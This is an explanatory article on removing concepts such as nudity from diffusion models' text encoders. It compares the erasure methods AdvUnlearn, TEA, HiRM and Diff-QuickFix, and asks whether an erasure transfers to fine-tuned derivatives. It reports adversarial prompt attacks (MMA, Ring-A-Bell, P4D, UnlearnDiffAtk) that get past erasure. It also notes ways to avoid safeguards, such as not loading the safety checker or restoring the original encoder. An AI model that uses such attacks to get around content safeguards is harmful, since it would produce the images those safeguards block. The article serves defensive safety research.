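# Whether removing a concept from a diffusion model's text encoder carries over to fine-tuned derivatives of the model

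## What is a shared text encoder, and what does it mean for erasure to carry over?

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written prompt. Most of the open ones, whose weights anyone can download, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is the best-known family. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides it into a text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, a denoiser that produces a compressed image guided by those vectors, and an autoencoder whose decoder turns the compressed image into pixels.

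Different models often have the same text encoder because developers tend to take a public one and build the rest of the model around it. If someone changes the encoder's weights so that a prompt for a nude figure no longer produces one, the changed encoder might have the same effect in other models that accept it, including versions that users have fine-tuned. Erasure carries over when a removal done on one model reduces the output of the banned content in another.

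### One prompt through Stable Diffusion

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.x is the text half of the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. A tokenizer first splits a prompt, such as "a red bicycle against a brick wall", into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pads the list to 77 positions, the most the encoder accepts. The encoder then outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each position.

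Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEA* that self-attention inside the encoder mixes information across positions, so a vector can reflect more than one word. In CLIP, each position carries information about the words before it, while in T5, a Google text encoder that newer models add, it carries information about the words on both sides. The vector at "bicycle" therefore also reflects "red". A banned word affects the vectors of neighbouring words in the same way, which makes it harder to remove.

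The denoiser works on a compressed version of the image rather than on its pixels. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from the Munich research group that released the model, gives a downsampling factor of 8, so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, about one forty-eighth as many numbers. Generation starts with a grid of noise. At each step the denoiser, a U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.x, estimates the remaining noise, and the program removes some of it.

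The prompt enters through layers called cross-attention. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, define them as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V=W_V\,\tau(y).$$

Here $y$ is the prompt, $\tau(y)$ the encoder's output, $\varphi(z_t)$ the denoiser's own representation of the noisy grid at step $t$, and $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. Every location in the image yields a query, and every token yields a key and a value. The better a token's key matches a location's query, the more of that token's value the location receives, so locations that will become wall receive a lot of "brick" and little "bicycle".

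The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ belong to the denoiser. The encoder supplies the vectors, but each denoiser learns its own way of using them, which fine-tuning can change.

Stable Diffusion also exaggerates the prompt's influence. At each step the denoiser $\Phi$ makes one estimate with the prompt vectors $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\emptyset$, and the program combines the two as

$$\tilde{\Phi}(z_t,c)=\Phi(z_t,\emptyset)+\alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(z_t,c)-\Phi(z_t,\emptyset)\bigr),\qquad \alpha>1.$$

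A larger $\alpha$ makes the image follow the text more closely, and presumably also amplifies any trace of a concept that an imperfect erasure leaves in the vectors. After the last step, the decoder turns the finished grid into a picture in a single pass.

Later models replace the U-Net with a transformer, and in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX the text and image positions attend to one another in one joint layer. The text encoder still processes the prompt, and the rest of the model still generates the image. Farashah and colleagues write such a model as $M=G\circ\tau$, where $\tau$ is the text encoder and $G$ is everything after it. If $G$ stays fixed, the words of a prompt can affect the image only through $\tau$, which is why researchers try to remove concepts there. Some models can take inputs other than text. Hugging Face's *Flux2*, the documentation for running the FLUX.2 models, describes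 options for supplying reference images and for supplying ready-made prompt vectors in place of text.

### Which models share which encoder

Rombach and colleagues originally trained the text encoder of their text-to-image model jointly with the denoiser. If later developers had done the same, each model would have its own encoder. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still presents joint training and a frozen, pretrained encoder as alternatives. Stable Diffusion uses a frozen encoder, CLIP, an idea CompVis credits to the paper on Imagen, Google's image generator. Because the CLIP weights stayed fixed during training, the denoiser was fitted to CLIP's output. Developers of later models used the same public weights in the same way.

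Podell, English and colleagues (2023) added a second text encoder in *SDXL*. *Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024) uses the same two CLIP encoders as SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, along with T5-XXL, and users can use public copies of all three, according to the file guide in Stability AI's code repository. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev combines CLIP ViT-L/14 with T5-XXL, and Hugging Face identifies both as the standard public releases.

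| Model | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | T5-XXL | Other encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | yes | no | no | none |
| SDXL | yes | yes | no | none |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | yes | yes | yes | none |
| FLUX.1-dev | yes | no | yes | none |
| FLUX.2-dev | no | no | no | Mistral 3 |
| FLUX.2 klein | no | no | no | Qwen3 |

The models in the first four rows all use CLIP ViT-L/14, but those further down rely on it less. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, it supplies all the information the denoiser gets from the prompt. In FLUX.1-dev, as Farashah and colleagues describe it, CLIP supplies only one pooled vector for the whole prompt, while T5 supplies the token-by-token sequence. Kim and Qi write that an erased CLIP encoder can be moved to models with a different structure as long as they still depend on CLIP. Such models can load the encoder, but that doesn't settle how well the erasure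 works in them, since a CLIP encoder erased for Stable Diffusion 1.4 would leave FLUX.1-dev's T5 unchanged, and T5 would still pass the full concept to the denoiser.

The two FLUX.2 models use general-purpose language models as their text encoders, so an erased CLIP or T5 cannot be swapped in, and text-side erasure would have to be done separately for each encoder. By default, the FLUX.2-dev software takes its prompt vectors from layers 10, 20 and 30 of the Mistral model, so a change confined to layers after 30 would not reach the denoiser. Findings about CLIP and T5 therefore apply to widely used older models, and only by analogy to the newest ones.

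Models with a "shared" text encoder use identical encoder weights, but each release normally comes with its own copy, so changing one copy doesn't affect the others. CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, for example, has separate folders for the text encoder, the tokenizer, the U-Net and the autoencoder. Other uploads pack everything together, such as a48oo's *stable-diffusion-3.5-fp8*, a compact version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with the text encoders built in.

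### How derivatives arise

A derivative is a model made by adapting a released base model. Most are made by one of the following methods, or by several in succession.

- **Full fine-tuning** continues the training of the base on new images and captions, and may change any of its weights. The person doing it chooses which parts to train. In *sd1.4 text*, a small user-made derivative of Stable Diffusion 1.4, only the U-Net changed; its maker kept the text encoder and the autoencoder frozen. Its encoder is thus still the original CLIP. Other makers train the encoder too, and theirs has drifted from the original by some amount.

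- **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) leaves the base weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ the adapted model uses $W+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. Users share the additions as small files and load them on top of a base of their choice. A LoRA can apply to the denoiser, the text encoder or both.

- **Merging** needs no training. Someone takes two models with a common ancestor and averages their corresponding weights, $\lambda\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\theta_2$. If the average includes the text encoders and only one of the parents has an erased one, the result lies somewhere between erased and intact.

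DreamShaper and Protogen are community derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.x that recur in research on erasure. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls them personalized models and treats them as dissimilar to Stable Diffusion 1.4, but treats version 1.5 as close to it. DreamShaper and Protogen are therefore a harder test of whether erasure carries over than a new version from the original developers, in which the denoiser has changed less.

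### What concept erasure is for

Concept erasure changes a trained model's weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, an artist's style or a particular person. Farashah and colleagues define the goal in terms of concept risk, the probability that an image shows the concept when the prompt comes from a given distribution. Erasure should bring that risk close to zero for prompts that used to elicit the concept, without changing the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. These aims conflict because a heavy change also affects harmless prompts, while a cautious one leaves gaps that adversarial prompts can exploit. Developers can change the denoiser, the text encoder or both.

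An alternative to editing the encoder is to remove the unwanted images from the training data and train the model again. CompVis acknowledge that the training data for Stable Diffusion v1 contain adult material. Retraining without it would mean repeating a run that they put at 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about 24 days on the 256 processors they list. Few people can do that each time a new concept becomes a problem. By contrast, Farashah and colleagues report that their encoder edit on Stable Diffusion 1.4 took five seconds to train.

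Another alternative is to check prompts or finished images and block the bad ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the safety checkers that developers first attached to diffusion models as inadequate, and Farashah and colleagues add that paraphrased or adversarial prompts easily get past keyword lists and image classifiers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also has open weights, so anyone running it at home can choose not to load its safety checker, which is stored in a separate folder. An erased encoder is harder to leave out because the model needs a text encoder to take a prompt, but the original CLIP is public, so a determined user can put it back.

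### Three cases

The base model is $G\circ\tau$, its erased encoder is $\tau_e$, and an existing derivative is $G'\circ\tau'$, where $\tau'$ equals $\tau$ if the maker left the encoder frozen. "The erasure carries over to derivatives" can refer to quite different situations.

In an **encoder swap**, someone loads the erased encoder into an existing derivative with no further training, and the model becomes $G'\circ\tau_e$. When the encoder has its own folder, this means replacing a few files. Zhang and colleagues loaded an encoder they had erased on Stable Diffusion 1.4 into DreamShaper and Protogen, and adversarial prompts succeeded less often in both. Farashah and colleagues moved encoders erased for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1-dev, which is not a derivative of Stable Diffusion 3.5 but has encoders of the same architecture.

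If the derivative's maker had trained the encoder, a swap discards $\tau'$ and whatever it had learned. LoRA files are a less clear case. A user who loads an old LoRA onto an erased base gets the erased weights plus an addition trained against the unerased ones. For the denoiser, this resembles a swap, but if the LoRA also changes the encoder, it may partly undo the erasure.

**Fine-tuning from an erased base.** The developer erases the concept before release, and users build new derivatives on $G\circ\tau_e$. Each derivative starts with the erased encoder, so nobody has to swap it in. The erasure may not survive the user's training, particularly if the training images contain the concept. A swap experiment cannot test this because it involves no training after the erasure. Farashah and colleagues leave resistance to such relearning as an open problem for their method.

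**An existing derivative that keeps its own encoder** is $G'\circ\tau'$ both before and after the erasure. No experiment is needed to establish that the erasure has no effect on it, because $\tau_e$ appears nowhere in the model, and the same prompt with the same random seed gives the same image as before. A measured drop after an encoder swap is therefore evidence only about derivatives whose users or hosts make the swap. Old weights do stay in use. CompVis' page for the first Stable Diffusion checkpoint lists 69,003 downloads in a single month. Publishing an erased encoder does not change those copies or any derivative already built from them.

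## How is a concept removed from a text encoder?

The published methods for removing a concept from a text encoder differ mainly in what they move the vectors of banned prompts towards and in how they keep the vectors of all other prompts from changing.

Researchers measure both how well the concept was erased and how much the erasure degraded images from other prompts. To test the erasure, they use adversarial prompts, which are designed to make an erased model produce the removed concept. The attack success rate is the share of these prompts that yield an image flagged by a detector. For nudity, the detector is usually NudeNet, a classifier that detects exposed body parts. To test for damage, researchers generate images from ordinary captions, often from the COCO dataset, and compute FID, which measures the distance between the generated images and a reference set (lower is better), and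 the CLIP score, which measures how well each image matches its caption (higher is better).

### The early methods

Basu and colleagues published Diff-QuickFix in 2023. They had used causal tracing, a way of finding which internal states of a network carry a piece of information, and concluded that CLIP's text encoder holds visual attributes mainly in its first self-attention layer. Diff-QuickFix rewrites only one matrix, that layer's output projection, so that a target such as "Van Gogh" lines up with a broader term such as "painting" (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026, *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*). The edit is closed-form, meaning that a formula gives the new weights directly without a training loop, and it runs about 1,000 times faster than full fine-tuning.

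This works well for styles and objects. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that uses a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, Lee and colleagues found that the erased style did not appear for 96.40% of the prompts for it, while a classifier still recognised the other styles 93.91% of the time. The method worked less well for nudity. On a set of user prompts that tend to produce sexual images, the share of images containing nudity fell from 24.81% to 7.09%, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273. Adversarial prompts tailored to the edited model still succeeded 53.52% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that nudity is a more abstract concept than a style, since it often arises from a combination of posture and exposed skin rather than from one word.

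Safe-CLIP, by Poppi and colleagues (2024), fine-tunes CLIP to remove inappropriate content in general. Farashah and colleagues list its need for a large dataset as one of its drawbacks, and it performed poorly in their tests, described below.

At the other extreme, Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, used four images per concept. Stable Diffusion's ordinary training adds known noise $\varepsilon$ to an image and reduces the error with which the denoiser estimates that noise from the caption. Fuchi and Takagi reverse this. They take images of the concept, with captions $y^*$ that name it, and train the encoder $\tau_\theta$ to increase the error:

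$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\varepsilon-\Phi(z_t,\tau_\theta(y^*))\bigr\|^2 .$$

Training updates only the text encoder's feed-forward layers and its last self-attention layer. The denoiser $\Phi$ and the encoder's other self-attention layers stay frozen. Because the error can grow without limit, training stops after four epochs for proper nouns and five for common nouns, which takes 7 to 8 seconds.

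The method doesn't specify a substitute for the removed concept, so prompts for it produce something related. "Eiffel Tower" gave other towers, and "banana" gave something like fruit. The method also has no term to protect other concepts and relies only on the change being small. After the Eiffel Tower was removed, the CLIP score fell from 0.283 to 0.262 for prompts about Tokyo Tower and from 0.286 to 0.281 for prompts about a triumphal arch. The method failed on "church" and "parachute", which Fuchi and Takagi attribute to how large an area such words cover in the encoder's representation. It also needed varied images, since the Eiffel Tower still appeared when they trained on only two.

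They disagree with Basu and colleagues about where the encoder stores concepts. When they trained only the matrix that Diff-QuickFix edits, "Snoopy" remained, whereas training only the feed-forward layers removed it by the fifth epoch. The two results can both be right, because Diff-QuickFix solves for the weights that produce a given substitute, while a few small training steps may not change one matrix enough to remove the concept.

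### AdvUnlearn: training against an attack

An erased model can pass a test on plain prompts and still fail on adversarial ones. ESD, a widely used method that fine-tunes the denoiser, is an example: Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on it succeeded 73.24% of the time for nudity. Their own method, AdvUnlearn, borrows adversarial training from image classification, where developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it. It has two levels:

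$$\min_\theta\;\ell_{\text{u}}(\theta,p^*)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad p^*=\arg\min_{p'\,\text{near}\,p_c}\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,p').$$

The lower level is an attack that starts from a prompt $p_c$ for the banned concept and searches for a nearby prompt $p^*$ that makes the edited model denoise as the original model would for $p_c$. The upper level then changes the weights so that $p^*$ stops working. Each round attacks the model updated in the previous round, so the attack keeps finding prompts that still work.

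When the weights being trained are the encoder's, the upper-level loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\ell_{\text{u}}(\theta,p)=\;&\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\Phi(z_t,\tau_\theta(p))-\bigl[\Phi(z_t,\emptyset)-\eta\,(\Phi(z_t,\tau(p))-\Phi(z_t,\emptyset))\bigr]\bigr\|^2\\&+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\bigl\|\Phi(z_t,\tau_\theta(r))-\Phi(z_t,\tau(r))\bigr\|^2 .\end{aligned}$$

The first line comes from ESD. Its target, in square brackets, is the guidance formula from the previous section with the sign reversed. It starts from the estimate for an empty prompt and moves away from the concept by an amount $\eta$. The second line, the retain term, penalises any difference between the edited and the original model's estimates for harmless prompts $r$, with a weight $\gamma$ of 0.3 when the concept is nudity. The 243 retain prompts each consist of "a photo of" followed by an object.

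Zhang and colleagues tried this loss, and parts of it, on both the U-Net and the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Part trained | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with attacks, no retain term | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
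| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Training the U-Net against attacks lowered the attack success rate to 43.48% but made the images worse. Adding the retain term restored image quality but undid most of that reduction. Applying both to the text encoder instead gave a success rate of 21.13% and a slightly better FID than on the U-Net, which is the main evidence for choosing the encoder.

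Plain ESD on the encoder has the lowest attack success rate in the table, but this should not count as successful removal. Its FID of 59.10 means that ordinary captions no longer produce normal images, and a model that produces poor images of everything will also produce few recognisable nudes. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a quality score.

Before running these tests, Zhang and colleagues had reasons to expect the encoder to do better than the U-Net. It has fewer weights, so it should converge faster, and Basu and colleagues had already traced visual attributes to its first layer. Training only that layer was enough for styles and objects but not for nudity, where robustness kept rising as Zhang and colleagues trained more layers. AdvUnlearn also did much better on styles and objects than on nudity, with attack success rates of 2% for Van Gogh's style and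 6% for churches, and FIDs of 16.96 and 18.06 respectively.

In the images from these models, the rest of the prompt still took effect after a concept was erased. With "garbage truck" erased, a prompt for a garbage truck in a parking lot produced a parking lot. With "tench" (a fish) erased, "baby tench in a pond" produced a human baby in a pond, so "baby" no longer had the meaning the user intended.

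The choice of retain set strongly affects how well AdvUnlearn resists attacks. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to remove prompts that might lead to sensitive images, such as those that stress attractive clothing. Without that filter, attack success rose from 21.13% to 38.03%. With filtered prompts built from ImageNet's object classes instead of COCO's, it was 45.07%. A plausible reason is that a retain prompt close to nudity trains the encoder to preserve part of what the first term removes. Reproducing AdvUnlearn with different harmless prompts could therefore give a much weaker result.

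AdvUnlearn is also slow. Each of its 1,000 iterations includes a 30-step attack and takes 78.57 seconds on an RTX A6000 graphics processor, for a total of about 22 hours. Farashah and colleagues give the total as about 15 hours. A version with a one-step attack takes 12.13 seconds per iteration, or about three and a half hours in total, but raises attack success to 28.87%.

### HiRM: changing the first block, judging the last

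Several later methods avoid the attack loop. *Buster* (2024) implants a "semantic backdoor" in the text encoder to reduce sexual and other unsafe output. DES (Ahn and Jung, NeurIPS 2025) fine-tunes the encoder to distort the embeddings of sexual prompts. It trains in about 90 seconds, according to Farashah and colleagues, but must keep a large codebook in memory and query it during training to find vectors to align with.

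HiRM, or High-Level Representation Misdirection, edits the first block of CLIP, as Diff-QuickFix did. Lee and colleagues first tried pushing that block's output for nudity prompts in random directions. Only 0.75% of images then contained nudity, compared with 7.09% for Diff-QuickFix, but the CLIP score fell sharply to 0.187. They attribute this drop to the first block producing a loose collection of features that many concepts share. Later blocks combine these features into a coherent meaning, so scrambling them damages every concept built from them.

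HiRM therefore separates the weights it changes from the place where it measures the error. For a prompt with the banned concept, let $h_i$ be the encoder's final-block representation at position $i$, out of $n$ positions. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\|h_i-c\,g_i\bigr\|^2,$$

where $g_i$ is the vector to move towards, $c$ sets how far, and $\theta_1$ are the weights of the first block. The error passes back through the frozen later blocks, so training looks for a change in the first block that alters the finished meaning of the prompt. When Lee and colleagues compared targets at different depths, early ones erased more but did more damage, and the last block gave the best balance.

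The method has two versions. HiRM-R draws a random direction for every position, while HiRM-S uses a meaningful target, such as a general description of a picture for an artist's style. Nudity has no obvious substitute, so Lee and colleagues construct one. They take the difference between the representations of prompts with and without nudity, such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment", and subtract it from the representation of a nudity prompt. The result should still represent the woman and the apartment.

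HiRM needs only a short list of nudity terms and no retain set. Lee and colleagues report that it uses 1.60 GB of memory, the same as Diff-QuickFix. Removing nudity takes 50 epochs with HiRM-R and 25 with HiRM-S. The loss has no term to protect other prompts, so they are presumably protected because only a small number of weights can change.

With HiRM-S, 96.20% of prompts for an erased style failed to produce it, no better than the 96.40% with Diff-QuickFix. HiRM-S did better on nudity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, attacks tailored to each erased model succeeded 19.01% of the time against HiRM-S and 53.52% against Diff-QuickFix. HiRM-S also had the better CLIP score, 0.306 compared with 0.289 (the unmodified model had 0.315). HiRM-R was somewhat worse than HiRM-S, with an attack success rate of 22.54% and a CLIP score of 0.304. Lee and colleagues note as a limitation that both versions apply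 the same rule to every position in the prompt, so words unrelated to nudity may lose information too.

### TEA: making two kinds of prompt indistinguishable

TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) trains on pairs of prompts. Farashah and colleagues had a language model write 50 explicit prompts and, for each, five anchor prompts that keep the scene but leave out the nudity. For example, "topless woman in garden" is paired with "woman in floral summer dress in garden". The resulting 250 pairs are the entire training set for nudity.

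Training alternates between two networks. One is a discriminator $D$, a small classifier that receives the encoder's vector at one position and estimates the probability that it came from a concept prompt. The other is the encoder, which training changes so that the discriminator mistakes concept prompts for anchors. Write $h^c_i$ and $h^a_i$ for the vectors of the concept and anchor prompts, $\bar h^a_i$ for the original encoder's vector for the same anchor, and $\langle\cdot\rangle$ for the average over all positions that are not padding. The two losses are

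$$\mathcal{L}_{D}=-\bigl\langle\log D(h^c_i)\bigr\rangle-\bigl\langle\log\bigl(1-D(h^a_i)\bigr)\bigr\rangle,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}}=-\lambda_{\text{adv}}\bigl\langle\log\bigl(1-D(h^c_i)\bigr)\bigr\rangle+\lambda_{\text{pres}}\bigl\langle 1-\cos(h^a_i,\bar h^a_i)\bigr\rangle .$$

The first term of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}}$ trains the encoder to make concept vectors similar to anchor vectors. The second preserves the anchor vectors' original directions. Without it, training could reduce the first term by moving the anchor vectors towards the vectors for nudity.

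If the encoder succeeds completely, no classifier can tell concept prompts from anchor prompts, and Farashah and colleagues prove a bound that relates how separable the prompts are to the risk of a banned image. In practice, TEA reduces the separation but doesn't eliminate it. Using simple linear classifiers trained on each layer's output, they found that concept and anchor prompts were harder to separate at every layer after TEA, especially the last ones. Concept prompts were still as easy to separate from unrelated COCO captions as before, so the encoder had not learned to encode all prompts alike.

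In other experiments, a discriminator given anchors from the frozen original encoder soon became too accurate to give the encoder a useful training signal, so the anchors come from the current encoder instead. The discriminator is also applied to every word, not only the explicit ones. When Farashah and colleagues restricted the alignment to the explicit words, the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts, MMA, rose from 1.20% to 28.30%, which fits with the mixing across positions described earlier.

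Farashah and colleagues built a second set of anchors, the harmless prompts TEA uses, by deleting the explicit word without adding any mention of clothes. Average attack success rose only from 1.14% to 2.50%, so TEA is less sensitive to the wording of its anchors than AdvUnlearn is to its retain set, although the two tests varied different things.

Training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes five seconds on an A100, for two passes through the 250 pairs. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, Farashah and colleagues trained each of the three text encoders with its own discriminator. Average attack success on that model fell from 42.79% to 7.49% with TEA and to 24.86% with DES. TEA's lower rate came with some loss of quality. Its CLIP score was 31.13, compared with 32.12 for DES and 32.25 for the unmodified model.

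### The methods side by side on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Farashah and colleagues tested four of the encoder methods on the same three sets of adversarial nudity prompts (MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D) and on 5,000 COCO captions. They multiply CLIP scores by 100, so their 31.45 is 0.3145 on the scale used above.

| Method | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average attack success | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
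| Unmodified model | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% | 92.58% | not given | 31.45 |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.10% | 65.42% | 50.37% | 55.96% | 10.34 | 31.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.10% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 1.38% | 14.37 | 29.17 |
| DES | 1.50% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 1.18% | 14.08 | 30.48 |
| TEA | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 1.14% | 13.96 | 30.72 |

AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA are practically tied on erasure. The averages for DES and TEA differ by 0.04 points, which is too little to favor either. The Ring-A-Bell percentages seem to come from a set of 107 prompts, so 0.93% would be one image. TEA is the worst of the three on P4D. Their image quality differs a little more. AdvUnlearn loses 2.28 points of CLIP score, DES 0.97 and TEA 0.73, though their FIDs are within half a point of one another. Training time differs most, from about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn to 90 seconds for DES and 5 seconds for TEA.

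Safe-CLIP has the best quality scores of the four, but more than half of the attacks still work against it. It does worse than ESD on the U-Net, which had an average attack success rate of 32.62% on the same prompts, although Farashah and colleagues conclude from their results that methods that edit the text encoder are more robust. Diff-QuickFix, which also edits the encoder, was weak against tailored attacks in tests by Lee and colleagues. Editing the encoder evidently isn't enough; the training objective also has to target the traces of the concept that adversarial prompts exploit.

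The same trade-off appears within each method when its developers vary the weight on preservation. When Zhang and colleagues raised AdvUnlearn's $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7, the CLIP score improved from 0.282 to 0.300, but attack success rose from 13.18% to 36.63%. The trade-off is milder for TEA. In a test on 1,000 captions, moving from its most aggressive setting to its most cautious one improved the CLIP score from 30.01 to 30.97 and raised attack success from 0.41% to 4.96%.

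FID and CLIP score are averages over everyday captions, so damage to concepts close to the erased one may barely change them. Farashah and colleagues tested for such damage by erasing ten celebrities at once with TEA. A face classifier recognised the erased people less than 1% of the time, but its accuracy on 100 other celebrities also fell, from 89.8% to 82.6%. A similar loss for concepts close to nudity, such as swimmers or classical statues, would hardly affect an average over COCO captions.

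The FIDs in this table are not comparable with those from Zhang and colleagues. AdvUnlearn scores 14.37 here but 19.34 in its own paper, where even the unmodified model scores 16.70. Farashah and colleagues give no FID for the unmodified model, and one lightly edited model in their comparison scores 5.52, so they probably measured distance to the original model's images rather than to real photographs.

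### Why AdvUnlearn scores both 1.38% and 21.13%

Both figures are attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and they differ by a factor of 15 because the attacks are different. The 1.38% comes from prompts that other researchers' attack tools had already produced. Farashah and colleagues ran the same prompts on every model, which simulates an attacker who cannot see the model's weights. The 21.13% comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran UnlearnDiffAtk on the erased model. This attack could use the model's weights to fit each prompt to what the erasure had missed.

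The contrast is clearer with P4D, which both groups used. When Zhang and colleagues ran the P4D attack against the finished AdvUnlearn model, it succeeded 19.72% of the time. Farashah and colleagues measured a success rate of 1.10% with the fixed list of P4D prompts. The groups also started from different prompts and may have set NudeNet's threshold differently, but tailoring the attack to the model seems to account for most of the gap.

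The higher figure matters more for open weights, since anyone who downloads the model can tailor an attack to it. Even that figure may be too low, because an attack that optimised an input vector directly, instead of searching for real words, succeeded against AdvUnlearn 39.44% of the time. Farashah and colleagues also ran tailored attacks and report the lowest success rates for TEA. In their celebrity test, one such attack succeeded 4% of the time against TEA and 6% against AdvUnlearn and DES each, but with 50 images per method, that is a difference of one image.

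It is unclear where HiRM belongs in this ranking, because Lee and colleagues did not test AdvUnlearn, DES or TEA, and Farashah and colleagues did not test HiRM. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, Lee and colleagues report 19.01% for HiRM-S, and Zhang and colleagues report 21.13% for AdvUnlearn. This two-point difference does not show which is better, because the same two papers report very different results for UCE, a method that edits the denoiser (35.21% in Lee and colleagues, 79.58% in Zhang and colleagues).

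## Why would an erased encoder work in a model it was not trained with?

A denoiser receives the prompt only as vectors from the text encoder. Suppose an erased encoder gives "nude woman on rooftop at sunset" the same vectors as "sunset silhouette in maxi dress", a pair from TEA's training set. Any denoiser that accepts those vectors will produce the same kind of image for both prompts, even one that played no part in the erasure. In practice, erased encoders leave some difference between such prompts, and derivatives vary in how they respond to it, so the erasure often carries over only in part.

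### A bound on the risk

Suppose we draw prompts at random from two collections, one of concept prompts and one of harmless prompts, for which TEA uses its anchors. The erased encoder $\tau_e$ turns them into two distributions of vectors, $Q_c$ and $Q_a$. For a denoiser $G$, let $h_G(z)$ be the probability that an image generated from the vectors $z$ shows the concept. Averaging $h_G$ over $Q_c$ gives the risk on concept prompts, $R_c(G)$, and averaging it over $Q_a$ gives the risk on harmless prompts, $R_a(G)$. If $Q_c$ and $Q_a$ are identical, then $R_c(G) = R_a(G)$ for any denoiser $G$. The distributions are identical when both collections produce the same vectors in the same proportions, even if a concept prompt does not match its own anchor.

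Proposition 1 in the TEA paper by Farashah and colleagues covers distributions that differ. It uses the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence, which measures how well the best classifier $\eta$ in a set $\mathcal{H}$ of yes-or-no classifiers separates two distributions:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(Q_a,Q_c)=2\sup_{\eta\in\mathcal{H}}\Bigl|\Pr_{z\sim Q_a}[\eta(z)=1]-\Pr_{z\sim Q_c}[\eta(z)=1]\Bigr| .$$

If the best classifier outputs 1 for 90% of the concept vectors and 30% of the harmless ones, for example, the divergence is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. It ranges from 0 to 2. The proposition states that

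$$R_c(G)\;\le\;R_a(G)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}}(Q_a,Q_c).$$

The proof uses a threshold classifier $\eta_t$ for each $t$ between 0 and 1, which outputs 1 when $h_G(z)>t$. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains $\eta_t$, the probability that $h_G(z)>t$ is higher for concept vectors than for harmless ones by at most half the divergence. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over all $t$, of the probability that it exceeds $t$. Integrating over $t$ therefore shows that the difference between the two risks is also at most half the divergence.

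TEA's training loss has two parts, one for each term of the bound. The discriminator part lowers the divergence, and the preservation part keeps the risk on harmless prompts low.

### From one denoiser to all of them

Farashah and colleagues prove the bound for one fixed denoiser, and the classifiers $\eta_t$ depend on that denoiser. A derivative's denoiser $G'$ has its own $h_{G'}$ and therefore its own threshold classifiers, and a set $\mathcal{H}$ chosen for the base model may not contain them. A low divergence over a limited set of classifiers therefore gives no guarantee for the derivative.

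The bound can be extended by letting $\mathcal{H}$ contain every possible classifier, which includes the threshold classifiers of every denoiser. Half the divergence is then the total variation distance $\delta$, the largest difference between the probabilities that $Q_a$ and $Q_c$ give to any set of vectors. The proof limits the difference between the risks in both directions, so for every denoiser $G'$ that accepts the encoder's output,

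$$\bigl|R_c(G')-R_a(G')\bigr|\;\le\;\delta .$$

No smaller number would work for all denoisers, because a denoiser could in principle produce the concept for exactly the set of vectors that best separates the two distributions.

The extended bound also covers a denoiser that someone later fine-tunes on nude images, as long as the encoder stays frozen. Such training could make nudity more common for all prompts, but if $\delta$ is small, asking for nudity could make it only slightly more likely than not asking.

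### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an erased encoder achieves $\delta=0.05$. With this encoder, the base model shows nudity in 1% of images from harmless prompts, and a derivative tuned towards nudity shows it in 35%.

| Model | Risk on harmless prompts | Risk on concept prompts if $\delta=0.05$ | Risk on concept prompts if $\delta=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 0% to 6% | 1% |
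| Derivative tuned towards nudity | 35% | 30% to 40% | 35% |

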